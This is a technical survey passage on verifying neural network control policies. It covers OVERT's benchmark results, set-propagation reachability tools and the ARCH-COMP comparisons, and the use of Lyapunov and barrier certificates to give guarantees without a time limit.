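The pendulum would satisfy its property even with the motor off. The TORA property is less demanding still, because no policy could violate it within 15 steps. The motor can affect the cart only through the term 0.1 sin x₃, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The point (x₁, x₂) starts at most 0.99 from the origin, and each step multiplies this distance by at most 1.005 and adds at most 0.01. After 15 steps the distance is at most 1.23, so x₁ cannot reach 2.

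In the version Johnson and colleagues defined, all four variables had to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. This is a meaningful test of the policy because the motor directly controls x₄.

A car that neither accelerated nor braked would satisfy the cruise control property, with between 1 and 2 meters to spare at step 55. The property still depends on the policy, because a car that accelerated hard would violate it. The proofs are valid, and some require a precise verifier, but they are better evidence of OVERT's speed and precision than of its ability to certify a policy on a task that requires skill.

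### The comparison with NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV and dReal on S1 and T1, the pendulum and TORA problems with the smallest networks. dReal is a general-purpose solver for nonlinear constraints over the real numbers, so the researchers used it to check OVERT's feasibility method. Each run had a 12-hour limit.

| Problem | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility |
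|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Timed out | 483 s, not proved | 99 s, proved | 77 s, proved |
| T1 | 12,655 s, proved | Timed out | 232 s, proved | 79 s, proved |

dReal needed about three and a half hours for T1, 160 times as long as OVERT. It has no special treatment for neural networks, and the researchers had to write a program that translated the control loop into its input format. The result supports their conclusion that general nonlinear solvers do not scale to loops with networks in them.

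The comparison with NNV is harder to interpret. On S1, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's during the first 20 steps, far too wide to prove the property. They then grew to a width of about a million and stopped containing the true reachable states. By steps 24 and 25 they had collapsed to lines. Sidrane and colleagues think numerical errors caused this. On T1, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8, which probably explains the timeout.

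These failures may not reflect how well NNV works when used as its developers intended. Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete-time plants themselves, and in their conclusion they describe the competing programs as "naive adaptations of existing tools". They ran NNV with approximate star sets, which are supposed to avoid splitting at each ReLU, yet they attribute the two million polytopes to such splits. They didn't divide the initial set for either tool, which made the comparison even-handed, but dividing it would have tightened both tools' results.

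The researchers left out Sherlock and Verisig because both are designed for continuous-time plants, which behave differently from their discrete-time versions.

### What the symbolic steps gained

The pendulum experiments give the clearest evidence that OVERT benefits from mixing concrete and symbolic steps. For both policies, boxes computed one step at a time became too loose to prove the property. Adding symbolic calculations at steps 10, 20 and 25 gave a proof. For S2, this raised the running time from less than 4 minutes to just under 12. The resulting boxes fit closely around a million simulated trajectories.

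The gain was smaller on the other plants. For T3 and C3, Sidrane and colleagues concretized every five steps because longer symbolic problems would have been too large, which limited how much the links between steps could tighten the sets. For cruise control, symbolic calculations at steps 20, 40 and 55 tightened the sets only modestly, which they attribute to the behavior of that particular loop.

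### Eighteen hours or nine minutes

The largest difference in running time in the experiments is between OVERT's two methods. For T3, the TORA problem with 300 ReLUs, computing the reachable sets took a little over 18 hours, while the feasibility method proved the same property in less than 9 minutes. The feasibility method was also faster on the pendulum, car and cruise control problems, but usually by much less.

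Problem size does not explain this. A symbolic calculation over five steps contains five copies of the policy, with up to 1,500 binary variables for the ReLUs, while the last feasibility problem covers all 15 steps and contains up to 4,500.

This is partly because each reachable set here requires solving eight optimization problems, whereas a feasibility problem requires no optimization. Sidrane and colleagues also suspect that the policy's wide layers make optimizing over the state variables particularly hard, but they do not test this.

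The plant's equations suggest another reason for the speedup. To find the largest possible x₄, the solver has to maximize the sum of the policy's outputs over several steps, which depends on the states of the policy's ReLUs. For the feasibility problem, the solver only has to determine whether x₁ can leave the range from −2 to 2. The policy has almost no influence on x₁, so the solver can probably rule this out without determining the states of most of the ReLUs. If so, the speedup would be smaller for a property that depends more on the policy, such as a limit on x₄.

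Sidrane and colleagues recommend the feasibility method whenever the user does not need the reachable sets themselves. The timings support this, although the more than 100-fold speedup on T3 is unlikely to be typical.

### The car that never arrives

None of the three car policies reaches the goal within 10 steps. OVERT showed this by computing reachable sets, none of which overlapped the goal. This means every trajectory fails, which is a stronger result than an ordinary refutation, where only one trajectory is shown to fail. A partial overlap would have been inconclusive.

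The time limit makes the outcome unsurprising. The car starts almost 10 units from the goal at about 1.5 units per second and has 2 seconds to get there, so it would have to average nearly 5 units per second. The original benchmark allowed 10 seconds.

VenMAS, another tool in the 2020 comparison, reported that the car is in the goal box after 24 steps from every starting state, but that from some starting states it is outside the box at 15 steps. For this problem, VenMAS replaces the nonlinear parts of the plant with small networks that approximate them, so these results apply to the approximation. They still suggest that OVERT's negative result reflects the short horizon more than a defect in the policies.

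The feasibility method also found real counterexamples for all three car problems. Sidrane and colleagues point out that this was trivial because every trajectory is a counterexample.

Johnson and colleagues report an earlier run that was a better test. It used a different pendulum policy and steps of 0.05 seconds, and required the angle to be between 0 and 1 radians from step 10 to step 20. In 70 seconds, OVERT found a violation at step 10, and a simulation of the original model confirmed it. OVERT then showed that the angle stays within the limits from step 11 to step 40. In this case, at least, the bounds were tight enough for the solver's counterexample to lead directly to a real one.

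### What affected the running time

With reachable sets, OVERT finished S1 and T1 in less than 5 minutes, and S2, cruise control and the three car problems in less than 15 minutes. Only T2 and T3 took hours.

The number of ReLUs does not predict these times well. C3 and T3 both have 300 ReLUs, but T3 took more than 70 times as long. The car's policy has one layer of ReLUs and about 1,500 weights, while the TORA policy has three layers and about 20,000 weights. Sidrane and colleagues say the number of weights is the likely cause. T3 also has five more steps than C3.

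The solver was much less sensitive to the zero-or-one variables that the bounds on the plant add than to those from the policy. A user can therefore tighten these bounds without slowing the solver much, at least on plants as simple as the ones tested.

The running time did not clearly grow with the number of state variables either. Cruise control has six state variables and 55 steps, while S2 has two state variables and 25 steps, yet cruise control took only 1.24 times as long. But its policy has about 60 ReLUs and S2's has 100, so the smaller network may have offset the time added by the extra variables. The nine problems differ in plant, network and horizon at once, so they cannot separate these effects. Sidrane and colleagues note that the number of linear regions in a network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although they saw no sign of this.

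In earlier runs from the 2020 comparison, OVERT took 17 hours and 45 minutes on a smaller computer to compute the car's reachable sets over 21 steps with the original policy. Akinwande and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OVERT, later described OVERT as one of the most scalable methods of its type, but said that such methods often require too much computation to be practical.

### Three small trials

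Sidrane and colleagues also tried three ways of extending the method. The first was to split the initial set into smaller boxes, which OVERT can process in parallel. Splitting made the reachable sets tighter, but they left its effect on running time for later work.

The researchers then tried to make the policy easier to verify by retraining one with the same layout as T1's, using L₁ regularization. This adds a training penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero and leaves the solver with simpler constraints. They observed "a significant speedup" in computing reachable sets but gave no figure. The speedup is of little use if the new policy controls the cart less well than the old one, and they did not study whether it does.

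The last experiment used tanh units instead of ReLUs in a pendulum policy with a single layer of 25 units. With symbolic calculations at steps 10 and 20, the resulting sets still fit closely around the simulated trajectories, although the researchers deliberately chose a smaller network than in their other tests.

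## Set-propagation tools and their yearly comparison

OVERT needed 18 hours for its slowest reachable sets, partly because each one required solving eight integer programs. Set-propagation tools avoid integer programming. They pass a set of states through the policy to get a set of control inputs, pass both sets through the plant to get the next set of states, and repeat. Because they do not search through combinations of ReLU states, a step can require little computation even for a plant with a dozen state variables. However, every step adds an approximation error that later calculations do not remove.

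In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call these tools propagative and contrast them with combinatorial tools such as OVERT. They consider propagative tools too imprecise and combinatorial tools too slow for large networks. They are developing a competing method, so their judgment needs checking against results.

Most of these tools work in continuous time. The policy reads the state at fixed intervals, and its output stays constant until the next reading (sample-and-hold). The tools have to enclose the states at every moment between readings, whereas OVERT encloses them only at the time steps.

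### Polynomial zonotopes

The shrinking loop, in which the policy outputs −x and each step halves the state, shows how a set can carry the link between state and control input. Suppose the tool describes the state and the policy's two ReLUs with a zonotope, using a new variable between −1 and 1 for the error of each ReLU:

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x − 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂

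x(t+1) = x + 0.5u = 0.5x − 0.125e₁ + 0.125e₂

The tool uses the same symbol for x in the plant and in the policy, so it can subtract one from the other. The new range is ±0.75, whereas separate bounds give ±1.5. The true range is ±0.5.

The remaining error comes from enclosing a bent function in a straight band. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the shared variables, so the band can curve. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value of x lies between x² and x² + 0.25, which gives

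ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625 + 0.0625e₁.

The error term is now a quarter as large. ReLU(−x) contains the same x² term, so the two cancel in u, and the new range is ±0.5625. Over many steps the difference adds up:

| Description of the set | Range after 1 step | Range after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Polynomial zonotope | ±0.5625 | ±0.003 |
| Zonotope | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
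| Separate bounds | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |

Polynomial zonotopes can also describe curved sets, such as the parabolic arc formed by the points (e, e²), which no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly. The reachable sets of nonlinear plants curve in this way.

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, applies polynomial zonotopes to control loops using a method that Kochdumper, Schilling, Althoff and Bak published in 2023. It passes the set through the network layer by layer and then through the plant. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note that many operations on polynomial zonotopes take only polynomial time, and that CORA can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

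The weakness is that the expressions grow. Every layer adds new error variables, and squaring an expression with 20 terms produces up to 210 different products. To limit this growth, a tool has to merge small terms into new error variables, and each merger discards part of the link that made the method precise.

### Following the edges of a box

*Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses a method that needs much less computation. It encloses the states in a box whose edges move over time. With n state variables, the box has n lower and n upper edges, and each edge has its own differential equation. An upper edge must move outwards at least as fast as any state touching it. These 2n equations form the embedding system, and solving it once, from a single starting point, gives boxes that contain every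 trajectory of the original loop.

The equations need bounds on the policy's output. Only states at an edge of the box can push that edge outwards, so a bound that covers the whole box can be too loose. Consider a continuous-time version of the shrinking loop, dx/dt = π(x), with the box [−r, r]. Over the whole box, the policy's output can be as high as r. With this bound, the upper edge would move outwards at speed r, and the box would double in width about every 0.7 seconds. Linear bound propagation gives π(x) ≤ 0.5r − 1.5x, which equals −r at x = r, so the upper edge moves inwards at speed r, exactly as the real trajectories do.

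However, a box cannot represent dependencies between state variables. Suppose the plant follows dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁, so its true trajectories are circles, and the box extends from −r to r in each variable. On the right-hand edge, x₂ can be as low as −r, so the edge moves outwards at speed r. In one full turn, the box becomes about 535 times as wide. Jafarpour and colleagues limit such errors by dividing the initial set, with settings that trade precision against running time.

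immrax, a toolbox from the Georgia Institute of Technology, includes this method and a newer one that replaces the box with a polytope. The newer method linearizes the plant around one central trajectory and moves the polytope accordingly. For the rotating plant, the sides would turn with the states and the enclosure would not grow.

### Taylor models and CROWN-Reach

Verisig had to turn its network into differential equations before a Taylor model tool could analyze it. Two successors, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR (from the ReachNN team), instead pass Taylor models directly through the network's neurons. This makes the policy's output a polynomial in the initial state, which preserves the link between the two. But a full polynomial of degree 3 has 10 terms in two variables and 455 in twelve, so precision takes much more computation as the number of state variables rises.

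JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network. In the 2026 comparison, its developers kept only the Taylor models' linear terms in the state on every benchmark for which they list these settings. They often split the initial set to make up for the lost precision.

CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, bounds the policy between two linear functions of the state and combines these with Taylor models of the plant. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the initial set and processes the pieces in parallel. Akinwande and colleagues point out that analyzing the network and plant separately helps a tool handle larger networks, but means it must work with two different kinds of description. This separation is unnecessary in discrete time, where Li and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN can bound the plant and policy together as one function.

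### How the yearly comparison works

Developers have compared such tools every year since 2019 at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. OVERT and VenMAS took part in 2020. CORA and POLAR joined in 2022, and immrax in 2025. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, when the participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

The organizers call the event a friendly competition because they want to show what existing tools can do, not rank them. They award no points. Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting compromises may favor some tools. The same twelve benchmarks have been in use since 2024:

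| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Keep a safe distance from a braking car |
| TORA | 4 | 10 or 20 | Reach a goal region, or stay within limits |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Drive a car to a goal region |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 10 | Stay over 100 feet above or below an intruder |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 s |
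| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | Keep angles and velocities within limits |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Keep sideways position and orientation within limits |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe region |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Climb to a given altitude and stay there |
| Docking | 4 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that gets stricter closer to the target |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal region |
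| CartPole | 4 | 500 | Balance a pole in the middle of a rail |

### Where the tools agree and differ

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), all five tools proved the cruise control property, immrax in 0.07 seconds and the others in 0.6 to 27 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV proved all three TORA properties, including the 20-second one that the OVERT paper had shortened, and refuted the airplane property. The airplane has twelve state variables, but that hardly matters for refuting a property, which takes only one bad trajectory.

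The other benchmarks separate the tools. A dash means that the developers listed no result:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 10 s | Proved, 16 s | Undecided | – |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 99 s | Refuted |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 2,399 s | Undecided | – |
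| Double pendulum, "more robust" policy | Refuted, 5 s | Refuted, 1 s | Refuted, 0.8 s | Undecided | – |
| Attitude control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 6 s | Undecided | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 30 s | Proved, 3,485 s | Undecided | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard policy | Proved, 423 s | Proved, 129 s | Not proved | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust policy | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 21 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 405 s | Proved, 42 s |
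| Docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | Undecided | – |
| CartPole | Proved for a smaller initial set, 241 s | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |

The unicycle benchmark uses the car from OVERT's experiments, with the original 500-unit policy. Three tools proved that the car reaches its goal when given 10 seconds instead of 2.

No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA, which used polynomial zonotopes, verified the quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. On the double pendulum with the less robust policy, CORA failed, but CROWN-Reach succeeded by dividing the initial set into 225 pieces and JuliaReach by dividing it into 72.

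How a policy is trained can matter more for verification than the choice of tool. The two navigation policies have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust policy about 200 times faster than the standard one, and JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the robust policy.

immrax's disagreements come from a change in the problem. It cannot model sample-and-hold, so its developers assume that the policy reacts continuously. From one corner of the initial set, the single pendulum then fails to get below 1 radian within half a second. In 2020, OVERT found a violation at the same moment in a discrete-time version. The property is apparently so close to failing there that small changes in the timing or the model decide it.

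In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, the immrax results table lists a refutation for attitude control, but the accompanying text describes a successful proof. The benchmark's description also gives the aim as showing that the property does not hold, although three tools proved that it does.

For 2026, Sasaki and colleagues report essentially no change in what the returning tools could prove or refute. JuliaReach became faster on several problems, cutting the double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14 and the 20-second TORA proof from 232 seconds to 66, but it slowed from 5 seconds to 8 on the robust navigation policy. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code, so some of the speedup may only make up for that slowdown. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described both better verification results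 and speedups of up to a factor of ten, but since then the tools have mostly become faster at problems they could already solve.

### The problems that remain open

No tool has proved the CartPole property for the full initial set. The policy makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 400 decisions before the pole has to be upright and still. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the approximations too loose. The target is also small, since the cart can start up to 0.1 from the middle but must end within 0.001 of it. The accumulated error therefore has to stay below a hundredth of the initial uncertainty. CORA proved the property for a smaller initial set, with 40 percent of the original width in each of the four state variables and less than 3 percent of the original volume.

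Docking is also unsolved, although its plant is linear and has only four state variables. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form. The initial set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest corner, 99 meters from the target, the spacecraft can start at 0.396 meters per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the top speed by 2 percent would overlap the unsafe states. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which brings every starting speed below 0.2. CORA's sets grew out of control even though its simulations looked stable.

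The quadrotor shows the effect of dimension most clearly. Its initial set is 0.8 wide in each of six state variables, and the other six start at zero. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a set a hundred times narrower in each of the first six. Covering the original set would take about a trillion pieces of that size, too many to verify, so a tool has to be precise over large sets.

### What the comparison can show

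Agreement between tools is useful evidence that a result is correct, because a programming error in one is unlikely to reappear in another. However, the tools are not fully independent, since NNV uses CORA to analyze nonlinear plants, and immrax and CROWN-Reach both rely on CROWN. Refutations are easier to trust because CORA and JuliaReach enclose the failing trajectory in a set that accounts for numerical errors, so the violation does not depend on the accuracy of an ordinary simulation.

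Running times are weaker evidence. The organizers have run all tools on the same server since 2023, but the tools are written in different programming languages, and the server's published specification lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach and immrax are designed to use. Developers also tune their tools for each benchmark. CORA's team adjusted its parameters for every problem, and NNV's team divided the pendulum's initial set into 1,400 regions. The published times don't include the work of finding such settings, which an engineer with a new system would have to do first.

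The benchmark networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the results are little evidence of how well CROWN-Reach handles very large networks, its main claimed advantage. Reusing the same twelve problems for three years lets developers measure progress, but it also lets them fit their tools to these problems. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer plants.

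The VerticalCAS benchmark requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools check only one fixed rule for the whole flight, choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest at each step. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step may not produce the worst flight, because it can trigger a different advisory later. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their VerticalCAS networks covered whole ranges of accelerations.

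The tools also refuted several VerticalCAS cases. This does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof, which required vertical separation only once the aircraft had lost horizontal separation. The benchmark counts any vertical separation below 100 feet during the first 10 seconds as a violation, even though the aircraft are then still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

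These results are for continuous-time plants, so they cannot be compared directly with OVERT's, although researchers have since rerun the 2025 benchmarks in discrete time. The longest benchmark covers only 40 seconds.

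## Guarantees without a time limit: Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A proof that follows the loop step by step covers only the number of steps calculated, which is 25 for OVERT's pendulum. Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method can cover all future time, but only for plants with few state variables.

Another way to remove the time limit is to use a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. Proving that this number changes as required at every step proves a property for all later steps. Lyapunov functions prove that a control loop settles at a target state, and barrier functions prove that it never enters an unsafe one.

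### One check for every future step

The shrinking loop from the earlier sections moves from x to x′ = 0.5x. Let V(x) = x². Then

V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25V(x),

so every step removes three quarters of V. Suppose a verifier has checked this for all x in [−1, 1], and has also checked that x′ stays in that interval. The result then applies to x′ too, and to the state after it, and so on without end. After t steps V is at most 0.25ᵗ, so the state approaches zero and never leaves the interval.

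The verifier analyzes only one step and does not pass an approximate set on to the next calculation, so there is no wrapping effect. If its bounds are too loose in part of the interval, it can split that part without affecting the rest.

For a general loop with target state x*, Li and colleagues require three things of a Lyapunov function on a set S:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

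Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the rate of convergence. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1 percent of its starting value within 44 steps. S must also be invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting in S can leave it. Every trajectory from S then converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges, and S is the part of it that the proof covers.

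The usual choice for S is the set of states where V is below some threshold ρ, because a trajectory along which V only falls cannot climb back over the threshold. But verifiers such as α,β-CROWN search boxes, and S has whatever shape V gives it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the target, define S as the part of B where V is below ρ, and check that every state in B meets at least one of two conditions:

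- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is not in S.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is in B.

A state in S can meet only the second condition, so its successor is in B and has a value of V below ρ. The successor is therefore also in S.

A barrier function h is at least zero at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state. The verifier has to show that the loop cannot go from h ≥ 0 to h < 0. In discrete time, it is enough that h(x′) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. For continuous time, Li and colleagues require h to change at a rate of at least −αh, for some positive α. This lets h fall while it is positive but not when it reaches zero.

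The rotating plant from the earlier sections, whose enclosing boxes kept growing, shows the benefit. Let h(x) = 2 − x₁² − x₂². Rotation does not change h, and h is at least zero everywhere in the initial square, which extends 1 unit from the origin in each direction. Since h is negative at every point more than 1.5 units from the origin, a single check proves that no trajectory reaches those points. This loop has no Lyapunov function that decreases at every step, because its states circle the origin without approaching it.

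Both V and h can be neural networks. In continuous time the conditions involve their gradients, so α,β-CROWN includes the gradient calculation in the function it bounds. Li and colleagues also describe control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted control input can keep h from crossing zero. If the control input enters the plant's equations linearly and the permitted inputs form a polytope, the verifier only has to check its corners. The result proves that a safe input exists in every state with h ≥ 0, but not that a particular policy outputs one.

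### Learning the policy and the certificate together

An engineer can write down V for a simple loop. For a neural network policy, researchers usually train V alongside the policy, in a cycle called counterexample-guided training:

1. Train the policy and V on sample states, with a penalty for violating the conditions.
2. Let a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and go back to the first step.
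4. If it proves that there are none, stop.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) applies this cycle to plants in continuous time. The penalty is the average, over the sample states, of the amount by which V is negative plus the amount by which it is increasing, with V² added at the target, where V should be zero. The search uses dReal, the general-purpose solver that timed out on OVERT's pendulum. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof, but a state it reports as a violation may only come within a small margin δ of being one. Such a state does no harm as an extra training example.

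Chang and colleagues tested four systems: a pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a two-link robot and a ducted fan, which models a landing aircraft with six state variables. V was valid within a distance of 6 from the target for the pendulum, 0.8 for the vehicle and 0.5 for the robot. They report regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller designed for a linear approximation of the plant. The article lists running times without a unit, but the work grows quickly with the number of state variables. The robot, which has four, took about 250 times as long as the pendulum, which has two.

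These results provide less evidence about neural network policies than the title might suggest, because the networks represent V, while the policies were almost always linear and started from the LQR solution. For the fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Yang and colleagues later noted errors and reproducibility problems in this work beyond two dimensions, so the results for the pendulum and the vehicle are more reliable.

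In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network policy together with a neural network V, which they believe nobody had done before. They used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. This makes the problem piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can find the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. Near the target, a piecewise linear network is usually a sloping plane, so V would be negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to the distance from the target, which makes V rise in every direction.

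They compared two ways of using the violations. One adds them to the training data, as in the cycle above. The other adjusts the networks directly to shrink the largest violation. On small regions, the average times were:

| System | State variables | Adding violations to the data | Shrinking the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
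| 3D quadrotor | 12 | Not finished after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that the networks fit the counterexamples but fail elsewhere, because a limited number of counterexamples cannot represent a twelve-dimensional space. They caution that the comparison is not conclusive. Larger regions took longer, about three hours for the pendulum and a day for the 2D quadrotor.

The 12-state result has a serious limitation, which is that the proof holds only for an approximation of the quadrotor's equations. Mixed-integer programs cannot represent the original equations, so Dai and colleagues replaced the plant with a third neural network fitted to them. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the original equations, V sometimes increased, although the quadrotor always reached its target.

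### Cheap counterexamples and one final proof

Yang and colleagues use the verifier only after training. During training, they look for violations with projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, without leaving the box. This is fast on a graphics processor but can miss violations, so the proof comes from α,β-CROWN, which checks the finished networks over the whole box. This verifier does not require the plant to be piecewise linear.

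| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the policy | Half-widths of the box B | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Four of 8 | 12 in each variable | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | Four of 8 | 3 in each variable | 39 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | Two of 8 | 0.75 in position, 90° in tilt, 4 and 3 in velocities | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | Three of 8 | 72° in angle, 18° in its estimate | 94 s |
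| 2D quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | Two of 8 | 0.1 m in height, 36° in tilt | 8.9 hours |

In the last two rows, the policy does not observe the full state, and the error in its estimate of each state variable counts as an additional variable. The box for the 6-state quadrotor is almost the same as the one Dai and colleagues verified, but this proof applies to the plant's own equations. The certified set S is only part of each box.

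The earlier pendulum results also depended on a very strong motor. Chang and colleagues, among others, allowed a torque of up to 8.15 times the largest torque that gravity can exert on the rod, enough to lift it from any angle. For the pendulum with only an angle sensor, Yang and colleagues limited the torque to a third of gravity's maximum. Such a motor can hold a leaning rod still only within about 19 degrees of upright, so the proof is more informative about the policy's skill.

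While comparing their verifier with an earlier one by Wu and colleagues (2023), Yang and colleagues found a programming error in the earlier one. For a model aircraft with six state variables, the code should have skipped only the box around the target where all six variables are within 0.1 of their target values. It instead skipped every state in which any one variable was that close, so the published "verified" result left about 47 percent of the region unchecked instead of a millionth of it. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues found that the new version could not finish training on this aircraft.

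### When no certificate turns up

If the search fails, the loop may still be stable. Take a plant and policy that together give

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂

x₂′ = 0.5x₂

Every trajectory converges to zero, but a verifier would correctly reject V = x₁² + x₂² because it rises from 1 to 4.25 in the first step from (0, 1). This counterexample rules out only that choice of V. Another choice, V = x₁² + 10x₂², decreases everywhere except at zero, which proves that the system is stable under the policy.

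Dai and colleagues note that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, so the difficulty is finding one. Neural networks help because they can represent functions of many shapes. Chang and colleagues point out that some simple systems are stable from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Even with neural networks, training may not find a suitable function, and when it fails, it is unclear whether the policy, V or the training procedure was the cause.

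This kind of certificate cannot be obtained for some plants. Dai and colleagues give the unicycle as an example: no policy that varies smoothly enough for their method can make it settle at a chosen state. Still, three of the set-propagation tools proved that a policy drives a unicycle into a goal region within 10 seconds. Bounded-time reachability therefore remains useful for tasks that end when the vehicle arrives.

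### Close to the target

The decrease condition is hardest to check where V is nearly zero. In the shrinking loop, suppose the verifier bounds V(x) and V(x′) separately on a cell from a to b, where 0 < a < b. V(x′) can be as high as 0.25b² and V(x) as low as a², so the check succeeds only if b is less than twice a. Seven cells on each side of zero are enough to cover all states with magnitude between 0.01 and 1. But no finite number of cells can extend the check to zero, because a cell that touches zero has a = 0 and fails.

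Chang and colleagues leave out a small ball around the target and describe disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. But for the two-link robot, the formula in the article gives the ball a radius of 0.1, a fifth of the radius of the region they checked. Li and colleagues keep a meaningful guarantee in continuous time by excluding a small set where V is at most c₁ and checking that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂. They also check that no trajectory with V up to c₂ can leave through the sides of the box. Every such trajectory then enters the small set in finite time and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target but enough for most machines.

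In discrete time, Yang and colleagues build V to be positive away from the target for any choice of weights, so they only have to verify that it decreases. They also changed α,β-CROWN to prefer splitting the box at the target, where the bounds must be tightest. An example program by Li and colleagues lets the decrease condition fail by up to a millionth. With their κ of 0.1, meeting this looser condition still proves that V falls to about 0.00001.

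### How much of the true region the proof covers

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that the certified region can be smaller than the true region of attraction, partly because simple forms of V, such as polynomials, limit its shape. Simulations often show this gap. Dai and colleagues' pendulum reached its target from many states outside the box they had verified. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal certified a policy that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. V decreased over a larger set than any certified region could cover, so the policy probably works from more states than the proof guarantees.

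Part of the gap came from how researchers chose the threshold ρ. Earlier methods proved the decrease over the whole box and then took the largest level set of V that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the loss with a two-variable loop that shrinks every state by 10 percent per step. With V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box, these methods certify only the inscribed circle, about 79 percent of the area, although no trajectory leaves the square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8 percent of the box.

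Their own condition certifies the whole square. It also does not apply to states outside S, and this exemption mattered even more for the quadrotor. When they required V to decrease throughout the box, gradient descent kept finding violations, and training never produced a policy they could verify.

A larger number of state variables also makes it harder to choose training data. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction then fills a vanishing fraction of any box around it, so almost all random samples fall outside the region. Its method uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that stays below 1 inside the true region and reaches 1 at its edge. The method chooses training states using an estimate of this function and expands the training box as the region grows. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) extends the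 approach to plants whose parameters vary. It first trains a working policy and a candidate V on counterexamples found by gradient-based search, then enlarges the certified region.

### Policies trained to be verified

In most of this work, the researchers chose the policy partly because they could verify it. Yang and colleagues penalize large weights for this reason, and their quadrotor policies have only 16 hidden units. A proof about such a policy does not apply to a larger one trained for performance alone.

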